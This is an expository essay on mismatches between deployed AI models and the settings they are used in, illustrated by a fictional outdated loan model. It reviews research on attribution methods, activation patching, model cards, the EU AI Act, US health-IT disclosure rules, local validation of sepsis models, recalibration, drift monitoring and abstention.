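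None of this would identify the new lending rule. A recession that led more people to take out a fourth loan would set off the same alarm even if the old rule were still in force. The new rule would set off no alarm on the day it took effect, because no one would have borrowed more yet.

A team that has outcomes from after the change can better identify where the model no longer fits. In *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025) keep the old model fixed and fit a correction to its predictions on new cases, with a penalty that pushes the correction for most inputs to zero. The inputs with a nonzero correction are probably those whose relation to the outcome has changed. In hospital data, they found that respiratory failure had become less closely associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. For Loandao,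 the correction should apply to active loans and offset some of the −6.

The bank might struggle to supply the data, though. If it rejects everyone with four loans, it never learns who would have repaid. It would have outcomes only where officers had overruled a rejection, and those officers would already have noticed the problem.

### What an attribution can catch

Some seams lie within the model's inputs, and attribution can in principle reveal them without anyone having to imagine the failure first. Bilodeau and colleagues mention the watermark on an X-ray as something a model should ignore. Suppose one hospital stamps its images and also treats the sickest patients. A model trained there could learn to treat the stamp as a sign of disease, and it would then fail at a hospital that stamps none of its images or all of them. A saliency map that highlighted the stamp could warn a radiologist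 before any patient was harmed, while a team tracing seams in a workshop might not have thought of watermarks.

The evidence for this is weaker than the example suggests. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on artefacts they had planted in the data. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation revealed this reliance: feature attributions, scores for recognisable concepts, and lists of the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user didn't already know which artefact to look for, especially if the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact the model did not use.

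*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing from its own measure that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. For now, attribution seems more reliable for checking whether a model uses a suspected cue than for finding cues nobody suspected.

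Nadia's case is similar. In Ehsan and colleagues' fictional scenario, nothing about the feature-level explanation seems off to her, which is a lot to assume given the numbers above. If she knows that the limit is now five, and her screen shows "active loans: 4" with by far the largest number beside it, she has a good reason to look again. She might still accept the rejection, because four loans can be a real credit risk even when they are legal. She can't tell from a share of −5.4 whether the model learned this risk from past repayments or absorbed a cutoff from an old rule.

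A counterfactual would give Nadia a much better clue. If the program reported that it would have approved Ahmed with three loans, the old limit would be on the screen, and anyone who knew both limits could recognise it. *Rules or Weights* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) explains that weights show people which inputs have more influence but not how to change the result, whereas rules give the thresholds at which it changes. In the study, people also predicted a model's output less accurately when they had to remember its rules than when they could read them, so the threshold would help Nadia most if it appeared beside the application.

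An officer who knew only the old limit would find the same counterfactual reassuring.

So the claim that feature explanations reveal no problem is too strong if it covers every officer and every display, though it is right about officers who missed the change in the rules. The case for a separate notice about the loan limit depends on how many of the bank's staff know the current regulation and would think of it while reading an explanation, which the story leaves open. If nearly all of them would, a clear counterfactual might achieve most of what the notice would. The counterfactual would also appear only where it applied, and nobody would have to remember to withdraw it.

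### When the explanation misdescribes the model

The loan attributions were exact because Loandao's score is a sum of independent parts. Most models that people need help understanding are more complicated, and their attributions can be a poor guide even to the model itself. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a correlation of 1 would mean they ranked the inputs identically).

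Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more basic limit. Suppose an officer uses only the attribution to judge whether a higher value of some input would raise or lower an applicant's score. Her method's specificity is her accuracy on models where it would raise the score, and its sensitivity is her accuracy on models where it would lower the score. If the attribution method's shares add up to the full amount being explained and it treats separate inputs separately, as SHAP does, then the worst-case sum of specificity and sensitivity is never more than 1. A coin toss also gives a sum of 1, with 0.5 on each.

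The attribution depends partly on how the model treats the background cases, which may be nothing like the applicant. The proof uses this to construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the applicant and any chosen attribution, by adjusting the model's output on cases far from the applicant. This requires a class of models flexible enough to include such constructions, so the proof applies to neural networks but not to linear models like the toy version of Loandao.

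Because the worst case may not be typical, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP did about as well as guessing, both at finding which way to change an input and at finding which inputs the model was sensitive to. Simpler methods such as LIME did better on some tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images. They also describe a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, an inference that the theorem does not support.

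*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs cases in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only input that matters for the prediction and nonzero scores to inputs that don't matter.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly changing the input and running the model again. A loan officer could try the application with three loans, then two, then five, and note where the model's output changes. This takes more computation than a single prediction, but it directly tests the behaviour she wants to know about.

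*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining, and complete, meaning that it orders every input, all at once. Given two correlated inputs, one model may rely more on the first, while an equally good retrained model relies more on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both models must therefore either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two inputs tied.

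Caraker and colleagues give an example from lending, where income and the ratio of debt to income tend to be closely correlated. When a model is trained 20 times with only the random starting point changed, SHAP can rank each of the two as the main factor in about half the runs. The reasons that a US bank must give rejected applicants could then depend on chance. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68 per cent.

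Their theorem concerns an input's importance across all cases, but a similar swap in a single explanation would matter to Nadia. If Loandao also had an input for total debt, the explanation might attribute Ahmed's rejection to his active loans in one version of the model and to his total debt in the next. Only the explanation that names the loans would remind her of the regulation. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of 25 or more models, which makes the ranking stable but produces ties between inputs that carry the same information. If a bank did this but used only one of the models to make decisions, Ahmed's explanation would describe the average of the models rather than the one that rejected him.

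Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked how much anyone learns from an explanation of one case. They start with all the models the program might contain. Its output for Ahmed rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining models less complex. Complexity here means roughly how well a set of models can fit random noise.

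By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model may be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative if it may be any smooth function. In the loan case, knowing that the program approves Ahmed with three loans wouldn't show what it does with two, because an arbitrary model might reject him with two. The explanations become informative when one also knows that the model is simple in some way, such as that the tree is shallow or the output changes only gradually. A developer could also vouch that an explanation holds for all similar cases. If the bank knew from its vendor that an extra loan never improves an applicant's score, Nadia could infer from one counterfactual that the program would also approve Ahmed with two loans, one or none.

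Better methods and fuller disclosure might overcome many of these difficulties. Nadia would then have a more accurate picture of what Loandao does, but she would still need the regulation to see that Loandao is out of date.

### A seam inside a language model

Lincroft and colleagues address a seam between a chat window and the language model behind it. This seam arises from the false assumption that a finished reply adequately explains how the model produced it. Their browser tool, PatchLens, lets people with no training in machine learning examine that process.

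When a user types a prompt, PatchLens shows a grid with a row for each token (a word or piece of a word) and a column for each layer (one of the model's successive processing stages). It fills the grid using a technique called the logit lens, which takes the model's internal state for each token at each layer and applies the step that normally predicts the next word after the last layer. Each cell shows the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

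These words show what information is present at some stage, but the model may not use it. PatchLens lets users test whether it does through activation patching. The model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The user drags a cell from the Eiffel Tower grid onto the matching layer of the Colosseum grid, and the model runs again with that one internal state replaced. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied state carried information that the answer depends on. That information may also exist elsewhere in the model, and the same cell may not matter for another pair of sentences.

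Patching shows how a model reaches an answer more convincingly than an attribution does, because the user changes part of the computation and observes the effect. But the argument from the two worlds still applies, because a patched run depends on the model and the two prompts. If a chatbot trained before 2021 told Nadia that the legal limit was three loans, PatchLens might help her find an internal state that the answer depended on, but she would have to learn elsewhere that the limit is now five.

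The design came out of a workshop where 13 philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through programming notebooks. Most had little experience reading heatmaps, and several wanted to intervene in the model as well as observe it. Lincroft and colleagues therefore put readable words in the cells and let users make the patch with a single drag of the mouse. They followed an older principle of seamful design that people who are meant to understand or change a mechanism need a representation they can manipulate directly.

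In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the architecture of a small language model. After exclusions, 32 people remained in the PatchLens group and 29 in the other. On a 13-question test about how language models produce text, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66, a difference of −1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval −2.78 to 0.34). The study could reliably detect only differences of 2.2 questions or more. The result is inconclusive, but it is compatible with a sizeable advantage for Transformer Explainer and at most a very small one for PatchLens. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

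PatchLens users explored more. Of the 32, 21 wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. The tools' designs explain some of this difference. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests trying one's own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place. PatchLens users also reported slightly less mental effort, with a median of 7 out of 10 versus 8.

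In the Transformer Explainer group, 45 per cent complained of jargon or missing background knowledge, compared with 10 per cent of PatchLens users. But 35 per cent of PatchLens users had trouble finding their way around the interface, compared with 10 per cent of the other group. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people have to learn how to use a display meant to reveal a mechanism. Learning to use it may also make people too confident. PatchLens users rated their understanding higher than their answers justified on six of the nine topics in the test, and Transformer Explainer users did so on one.

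## Documenting training data and known limits

A bank buying a lending model can ask the vendor to describe the model's training data and known limits. If every vendor answers the same questions, the bank can compare products before choosing one, and an auditor can later check the answers against the vendor's records or rerun the tests.

Standard questions also make omissions easier to notice than a workshop does. If a team in a workshop doesn't think of a change in the lending rules, nobody notices, because the list of seams looks complete without it. On a form with a field for the date of the last update, a missing answer leaves a visible blank. The vendor can also fill in the date without having to imagine how the model might fail.

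Readers have to compare the documentation with their own conditions. A vendor can state that it trained its radiotherapy software on data from North American patients, but a clinic in South Asia has to add that its electricity often fails.

### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018. A datasheet accompanies a dataset and records why its creators made it, how they collected it, what it contains, which uses suit it and who maintains it. It is mainly for developers looking for data to train a model. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe the trained model instead. A card lists the model's intended uses, the uses its makers advise against, and its test results. Ideally it breaks the results down by group, so that readers can see if a model with a good average does badly for older women, for example.

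Both formats assume a reader who knows some machine learning. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, adapted the datasheet for people who use a system but didn't build it. After trying infographics and flowcharts, they settled on five categories, each with short questions and answers that a user can open or ignore. For Loandao, the categories might contain entries like these (the figures are invented):

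| Category | Possible entry for Loandao |
|---|---|
| Collection | 60,000 past applications, each labelled with the bank's decision |
| Demographics | 58 per cent men, 42 per cent women; 2 per cent under 21 |
| Recommended usage | Personal loans, not business loans |
| Potential issues | Errors in about 2 per cent of the income records |
| General information | The bank's own records from 2015 to 2019 |

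Nadia would see the same five entries for every applicant. A different technique, training data attribution, traces a single prediction back to individual training examples. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, give the usual definition, in which the score of a training example z is the change in the model's error on one test case when developers retrain the model without z:

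τ(z, test case) = error without z − error with z

A positive score means that z helped the model get the case right. If approval is the right answer for Ahmed, old rejections of people with four loans would probably have negative scores, and their dates might help Nadia find the outdated limit. But the program can't compute an error until somebody enters the right answer. A person who didn't know about the new rule would enter "reject", and the same old rejections would then seem to have helped. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from ten interviews that the main audience for this technique is developers rather than the people who use their models.

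### What readers thought of the explanations

Anik and Bunt began by interviewing 17 people, 15 of them from outside machine learning, and showing them an early prototype. Nine did not know that machine learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that a program should be fair because computers are accurate. Everyone liked the idea of learning about the training data. Sixteen thought this information could affect their trust in a system, and 14 found the prototype comprehensive enough to help, although three wanted more depth.

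The two machine learning experts in the group had doubts because they expected the public to misunderstand some of the information and ask questions that somebody would have to answer. One of them, who had built such systems, suggested leaving out the list of known issues because people who saw it would complain about the dataset no matter how fair the system was.

After the interviews, Anik and Bunt made almost all the answers more detailed. They also removed the items on the dataset's creators, funding and maintenance, which participants had understood but rated low on usefulness. The maintenance item would have been the natural place for Nadia to learn that nobody had updated Loandao's data since 2020. People rate information by what they expect to need, and few expect to need a maintenance record until something has gone wrong.

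The second study tested the revised version on 27 people. Nine had some experience of machine learning, eight had a background in computing or engineering but no machine learning experience, and ten had neither. Each participant considered four imaginary systems in random order and read an explanation of each system's training data.

One system recommended bail decisions and another recognised facial expressions. Both systems' explanations contained obvious warning signs, such as small samples, unbalanced groups and earlier problems with the dataset. The other two systems recommended university admissions and identified speakers from recordings, and their training data looked fairly balanced. Participants rated each system in a questionnaire and took part in a 40 to 60 minute interview at the end.

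| Median rating (possible range) | Balanced data | Data with warning signs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31 | 26.5 | 0.00028 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 | 0.00008 |
| Fairness of the training (1–7) | 5 | 4.5 | 0.008 |
| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5 | 4 | 0.011 |
| Explanation gave an idea of the data (1–7) | 6 | 6 | 0.791 |

People trusted the systems less when the data looked worse, and they found the explanations equally informative either way. But the data with warning signs always belonged to systems that dealt with bail decisions or facial expressions, so some of the lower trust could reflect unease about letting a computer advise a court. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations raise or lower trust overall.

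The interviews are better evidence that the content mattered. All 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, and 22 attributed this to particular facts in the explanations. One pointed out that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". The other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided an explanation at all, which suggests a vendor could gain some people's trust by publishing the details of a poor dataset.

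Demographics had the most influence, according to 18 of the 27. One participant imagined being an applicant from India whom the admissions system had rejected, and finding that Indians made up only 1 per cent of its training data. Documentation can reveal a seam that its authors never listed when readers compare a fact about the data with a fact about their own situation. This works best when the two facts are of the same kind, as nationality is here. Nadia, for example, could not compare a banking regulation with a table of applicants' ages and sexes.

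Most participants (21) said that the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent. The other six found them insufficient, and three of those six, all experts, also wanted to know which factors the system used in its decisions. Four of the nine experts thought the explanations would better suit people with training like theirs. None of the 18 other participants thought so, and everyone except one person, who had some difficulty with the English, reported that the explanations were easy to understand. But the study didn't test their understanding, and some PatchLens users overrated their knowledge of language models, which is a reason not to rely on such reports. The questionnaire ratings didn't differ significantly by expertise, but each group had only eight to ten people, so the study could have missed all but large differences.

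Both studies measured perceptions. Participants didn't have to accept or reject any output, so the studies couldn't measure whether they made correct decisions. Trust in a system with balanced data can also be misplaced. Loandao's training data could have had equal numbers of men and women and still come entirely from the years of the three-loan limit. Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data*, acknowledge that role-play is a poor substitute for using a real system and call for objective measures to complement the questionnaires.

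Their later research focused more on what people do with the information. The University of Manitoba's *Data-Centric Explanations*, a list of the project's publications, includes a 2023 paper on the negative consequences of these explanations and how to mitigate them. It also lists a 2024 study of the critiques users make of AI systems with the help of training data explanations, and how presentation style affects those critiques. Nadia needs reasons to contest a rejection, so a critique is more useful to her than a trust rating. But a sound critique of a dataset may be irrelevant to the case in front of her. She could correctly complain that Loandao was trained on few applicants under 21 and still accept its mistake about Ahmed.

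### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires documentation for "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses people's creditworthiness. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires the company that provides such a system to give instructions for use to the organisation that deploys it. The instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in the provider's tests, the arrangements for human oversight and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and relevant information about the training data.

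Two of the other required items come close to describing seams. The provider must list "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect accuracy, and say what maintenance the system needs and how often. A provider could have foreseen in 2020 that lending limits change, and told the bank to check the model whenever one did. The bank would then have had an instruction to follow in 2021. But Article 13 directs this information to the bank, so Nadia would benefit only if the bank acted on it or passed it on.

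These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

The same regulation exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private bank could therefore go on using an unchanged Loandao without its provider ever having to write the instructions, even though an unchanged model is especially likely to become outdated as rules change.

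Since January 2025, developers of certified health software in the United States have had to give users 31 "source attributes" about any predictive tool it offers, such as an alert for sepsis. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, ONC (2024), set this requirement in HTI-1, a rule for certified electronic health records. The requirement is about to end. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes include who built the tool and who paid for it, its known risks, the data it learned from, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. Anik and Bunt's participants had rated two of these items, funding and maintenance, low on usefulness.

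HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the description had to be in plain language and accessible to users from the software, either on the screen or through a link. A doctor therefore had more direct access to this information than Article 13 would give a loan officer.

In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would withdraw the requirement. According to Covington's *HHS proposes changes to the health IT certification program* (2026), the rule would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven more, including the one with the AI "model card" requirements. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists the agency's reasons as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

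The final rule, which ONC announced on 26 October 2026, is much narrower than the proposal. It removes only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still ends the model card requirement (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few amendments that follow on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so the disclosure duty will have lasted about two years.

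ONC's point about clinical utility is hard to refute with studies like Anik and Bunt's, which did not involve clinical decisions. But the agency proposed withdrawing the duty less than a year after it began, which left little time to demonstrate a benefit. The documentation can also help a hospital choose between two sepsis alerts, even if its doctors never open it. Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, but if each asks different questions, the answers will be harder to compare.

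A separate agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regulates software that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data used to develop and test it, its performance and its known limitations. The draft included a sample model card as one way to organise this information. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, whereas HTI-1 made disclosure a condition of certification.

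### Two descriptions of one loan model

Suppose the bank wrote both a model card and a seam notice for Loandao. An entry on the model card might read as follows (the wording and figures are again invented):

> Loandao advises loan officers on personal loans. We last updated it in 2020, using 60,000 of the bank's decisions from 2015 to 2019. On 10,000 other applications from those years, it reached the right decision in 90 per cent of cases (91 per cent for men and 89 per cent for women). It is less reliable for applicants under 21.

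The seam notice, a shorter form of the one on Nadia's Reflection Card, might read:

> Loandao rejects applicants with more than three active loans, which was the limit when we last updated it in 2020. The limit has been five since 2021, so applicants with four or five active loans should get a manual review.

Every figure in the model card could be correct, and an auditor who repeated the test on the old applications would get 90 per cent again, but the card lacks the local fact, the 2021 regulation. Even an officer who knew about the regulation would have to remember the card while looking at an application. Participants in Anik and Bunt's second study spent an average of 31 minutes on four explanations and their questionnaires, or nearly eight minutes per system. An officer might spend that long once on a program she uses every day, but not on every rejection.

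Nadia knows which rejections to doubt because the seam notice gives her the local fact where she needs it. But the notice doesn't show how Loandao performs across all applicants, or even across those with four or five loans, so she doesn't know how many of those rejections are wrong.

That number could vary widely. Suppose one applicant in ten has four or five active loans, and Loandao rejects them all. Under the old limit these rejections were all correct, so they contributed 10 of the 90 percentage points of accuracy on the card, and the other applicants contributed 80. If half of the rejections are wrong under the new limit, accuracy in this group falls from 100 to 50 per cent, but overall accuracy falls only to 80 + 5 = 85 per cent. If most of these applicants would fail on other grounds and only one rejection in ten is wrong, overall accuracy is 80 + 9 = 89 per cent. The notice would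 be worded the same in both cases, although manual reviews would reverse five times as many wrong rejections in the first.

Updating the overall accuracy on the model card wouldn't help Nadia much, since it could fall to 85 per cent for many reasons. She needs the result for applicants with four or five loans, and a card that reports results by age and sex would omit it unless somebody already suspected that the number of loans mattered. Once the bank knows about the seam, it knows which group to measure. The manual reviews could supply the data, because they would show how often a person would have approved an applicant whom Loandao rejected.

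## Removing the mismatch before use

The notice on Nadia's screen asks her to refer certain rejections to an underwriter, but the bank could program Loandao to refer them automatically. The bank would only have to add one rule that sends an application to an underwriter whenever Loandao rejects someone with four or five active loans. This wouldn't require new data or a new model, and it would protect applicants whose officer never reads notices.

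Much of the case for prevention follows from this example. A notice works only if each officer reads it, believes it and acts on it every time, whereas a repair covers every applicant from the day the bank makes it. The people who build or buy a system also have test data, time to investigate and the authority to change things, all of which an officer with a customer waiting usually lacks. If no repair would make the system good enough, the organisation can decide not to use it, but Nadia can't.

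In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) want teams to consider that option before writing any code. They argue that some ideas for AI systems are unworkable from the start and that problems become harder to fix once a model exists. Techniques for making a model fairer, for example, can increase its bias if the data are badly skewed.

### What a task needs and what a model can do

Saxena and colleagues use "AI mismatch" to mean a gap between the performance a task requires and the performance a team can realistically expect. The required performance depends on the use. A rough transcript of a voicemail is good enough because the reader can guess the garbled words, but a court needs the exact wording.

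To find out what causes such gaps, they gathered 478 cases of harm from two public incident databases and from published classifications of algorithmic harms. They excluded deliberate misuse, such as deepfake pornography, and merged cases with similar causes and outcomes, which left 261. They then added 64 widely used applications, such as Siri, and 449 case studies from industry, so only about a third of the final 774 cases came from the collection of harms.

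The team rated every case on the expertise its task requires and on how well an AI system must perform to be useful. Five researchers then listed as many possible causes of failure as they could and met weekly for a year to sort them into seven factors. They settled disagreements through discussion, so another group might have grouped the causes differently. They turned each factor into a three-by-three grid, with the riskiest squares in red, on which a team places its own idea.

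| Matrix | What the team compares | A risky example |
|---|---|---|
| Required performance | Expected performance and the minimum the task needs | Facial recognition for police surveillance, with poor light and odd angles |
| Disparate performance | Expected gaps between groups and the importance of avoiding them | Benefit-fraud software that works worse for poor families |
| Cost of errors | Expected performance and the severity of errors | A self-driving car that often makes mistakes at high speed |
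| Data quality | The quality of the data and the task's tolerance for poor data | Factory inspection with inconsistent measurements |
| Model unobservables | The importance of missing facts and their effect on performance | A bail model with no record of the defendant's demeanour |
| Expectation of errors | How often users expect errors and how many they can tolerate | A sepsis alarm whose false alerts wear staff out |
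| Error detection and mitigation | How easily people can spot errors and how much work it takes to fix them | A legal motion with invented citations |

A team uses the first three matrices to judge the idea as a whole. The data quality and unobservables matrices help it estimate what performance to expect, and the last two help it judge how serious errors would be.

Saxena and colleagues applied the matrices to three pairs of systems. One pair comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. The tool estimates the chance that the child will enter foster care within two years, and a score above a threshold requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides this through a separate process. The county's other system, Hello Baby, estimates the chance that a newborn will enter foster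 care by age three, and the county uses the result to offer support that families can refuse.

Both systems rely on similar public records, which are patchy and sometimes out of date. The records also contain a seam much like Loandao's. Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse at the end of 2014, so reports from before and after the change aren't quite comparable. But errors have very different consequences in the two tasks. An error by the screening tool could help separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. Hello Baby's false alarms lead to unnecessary offers of help, and families it misses can still use the services open to everyone. Saxena and colleagues conclude that moderate performance is enough for Hello Baby, but that the screening tool needs excellent performance, which it is unlikely to reach with these data.

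They made these placements after the screening tool had drawn heavy criticism, and they based them on judgement instead of measured error rates. The pair is good evidence that changing the task can lower the performance a system needs, but weaker evidence that filling in the grids beforehand would have led the county to reject the first tool.

An AI mismatch can exist without a seam. A county might know how poor its records are, make no false assumption about them, and still introduce a tool that isn't good enough. Loandao could be an example of a seam without a mismatch, since it may have performed well enough for its task in 2020, and the seam appeared a year later. The matrices might not have helped the bank much, because none has an axis for how likely the rules are to change. Mismatches and seams overlap most on unobservables. If a model lacks a fact such as a patient's insurance, it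 can perform poorly because it relies on a false assumption about the clinic.

### Testing on local data

Once a team has settled on a task, it can run the model where it will be used without letting anyone act on the output. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this in a group of Massachusetts hospitals with a sepsis model from Epic, a US maker of health-record software. The hospitals matched the model's inputs to their own records and trained it on about 250,000 past visits. The model then scored patients every 15 minutes for almost six months, and the software stored the scores out of clinicians' sight.

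The results, from 198,494 visits, depended on the definition of sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked them correctly 89 per cent of the time under the definition most common in research, 94 per cent under one for hospital quality reports and 85 per cent under one for public health surveillance. At one possible alarm threshold, it caught 82 per cent of the cases that met the research definition, but staff would have had to check almost nine patients for each real case. A hospital can't use a local test to decide which definition it should care about.

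It can also make a model look better than it is when the model relies on what staff already suspect. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is possible, the 89 per cent fell to 75. The figure did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off instead. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends checking before deployment whether the clues a model's performance depends on will be available when staff most need its help.

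Despite these limits, local tests reveal failures that a developer's own tests miss. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), five kidney-disease models ranked every pair of patients correctly on data from their original source but did no better than chance on 100 patients from another. The sample is too small to show how the models would perform in a clinic, but it is enough to discredit their perfect scores. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that several of Epic's tools performed worse in hospitals than the company had reported.

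Testing a model on local data can show whether the inputs differ from those it was trained on and, once outcomes are known, whether the relation between inputs and outcomes differs too. If the model lacks a relevant fact, the test may reveal unexplained errors but won't identify the fact. It also can't detect changes that happen after the test. For example, Loandao would have passed if the bank had tested it on its own applicants in 2020.

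### Recalibrating and retraining

If a model ranks patients well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a hospital may be able to correct them with a formula. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *ARMD-Predict*, did so for models that predict whether an infection will resist an antibiotic:

logit(p_local) = logit(p_model) − logit(π_train) + logit(π_local)

Here p_model is the model's probability of resistance for one patient, π_train and π_local are the shares of infections that are resistant in the training data and at the new hospital, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). Suppose 20 per cent of infections are resistant in the training data and 40 per cent at the new hospital, and the model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of resistance. The odds at 40 per cent (0.67) are 2.67 times the odds at 20 per cent (0.25). Multiplying the patient's odds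 of 0.43 by 2.67 gives 1.14, or a probability of about 53 per cent.

The test treated each of four hospital systems in turn as the new site and used data from the other three for training. The correction reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates from 0.044 to 0.033 and improved 15 of 20 combinations of model and hospital. However, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used the new site's true resistance rate. In practice, a hospital would have to estimate that rate from past records, so the correction might help less.

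The formula assumes that resistant infections look the same in every hospital's records and differ only in how common they are. It moves all the probabilities in the same direction without changing their ranking, so it can't correct for a changed rule. For Loandao, a similar correction would mean lowering the pass mark. If the pass mark were −1 instead of 0, Ahmed would pass, but so would someone with seven loans and the same income and history, because the program records only whether an applicant has more than three loans. Someone with four loans and a lower income would still fail, even if the bank now wanted to lend to them.

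Retraining can change how a model ranks patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the same version of Epic's model at four other US health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own past patients. The adjusted models ranked pairs correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 84 per cent for the previous version. Epic had also redesigned the model, so local training may explain only part of the gain.

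Even after this adjustment, the alarm level that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia. A Michigan hospital that copied Emory's setting would have missed many more patients with sepsis. At these levels, 13 to 26 per cent of patients who triggered an alarm had sepsis, so clinicians still got many false alarms after retraining.

Retraining also requires examples of the new relation, which the bank lacks for people with four loans. Writing a referral rule by hand would therefore fix Loandao faster.

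### Monitoring after release

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns that certification before release can't replace monitoring afterwards, because a model can pass every test and then go out of date. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for such monitoring.

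Dolin and colleagues propose two kinds of statistical test. One checks whether incoming data differ from the earlier data, and the other checks whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount. The performance test needs outcomes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that these take 12 to 36 months to arrive in consumer credit.

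In the meantime, a bank can monitor the model's inputs for changes. A common measure is the population stability index, the sum of (q − p) × ln(q/p) over the categories of an input, where p is a category's old share and q is its new one. If the share of applicants with more than three loans rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the index is 0.2 × ln(3) − 0.2 × ln(7/9), or about 0.27. Many firms treat anything above 0.2 as a warning.

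Solozobov tested four similar monitors on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Their readings changed when Solozobov altered the inputs but did not change at all when only the outcomes changed, a kind of change the attribution-based detector also missed. Ordinary changes over the years also pushed the combined warning score to its maximum, so in later periods it could no longer distinguish real problems from the usual drift.

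*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that ignores harmless changes by tracking disagreement among plausible versions of a model. Solozobov points out that tracking disagreement can't detect a failure that all the versions share. For example, every version of Loandao trained on the old decisions would probably reject Ahmed.

To catch a change in the rules, the bank would do better to have someone compare each new regulation with the model's assumptions.

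### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A system can also withhold its output and leave the decision to a person when a case is unlike its training data. This should help with changed inputs, such as images from a new type of scanner, if the software can recognise them. Many detectors look for cases where the model is uncertain, or where its internal description of the input is far from those of the training examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither is the same as the input being unfamiliar. For instance, a model may be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous case. They found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

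Even a perfect detector would not flag Ahmed's rejection, because Loandao's training data contained many people with four loans, and the bank had rejected them all under the old limit.

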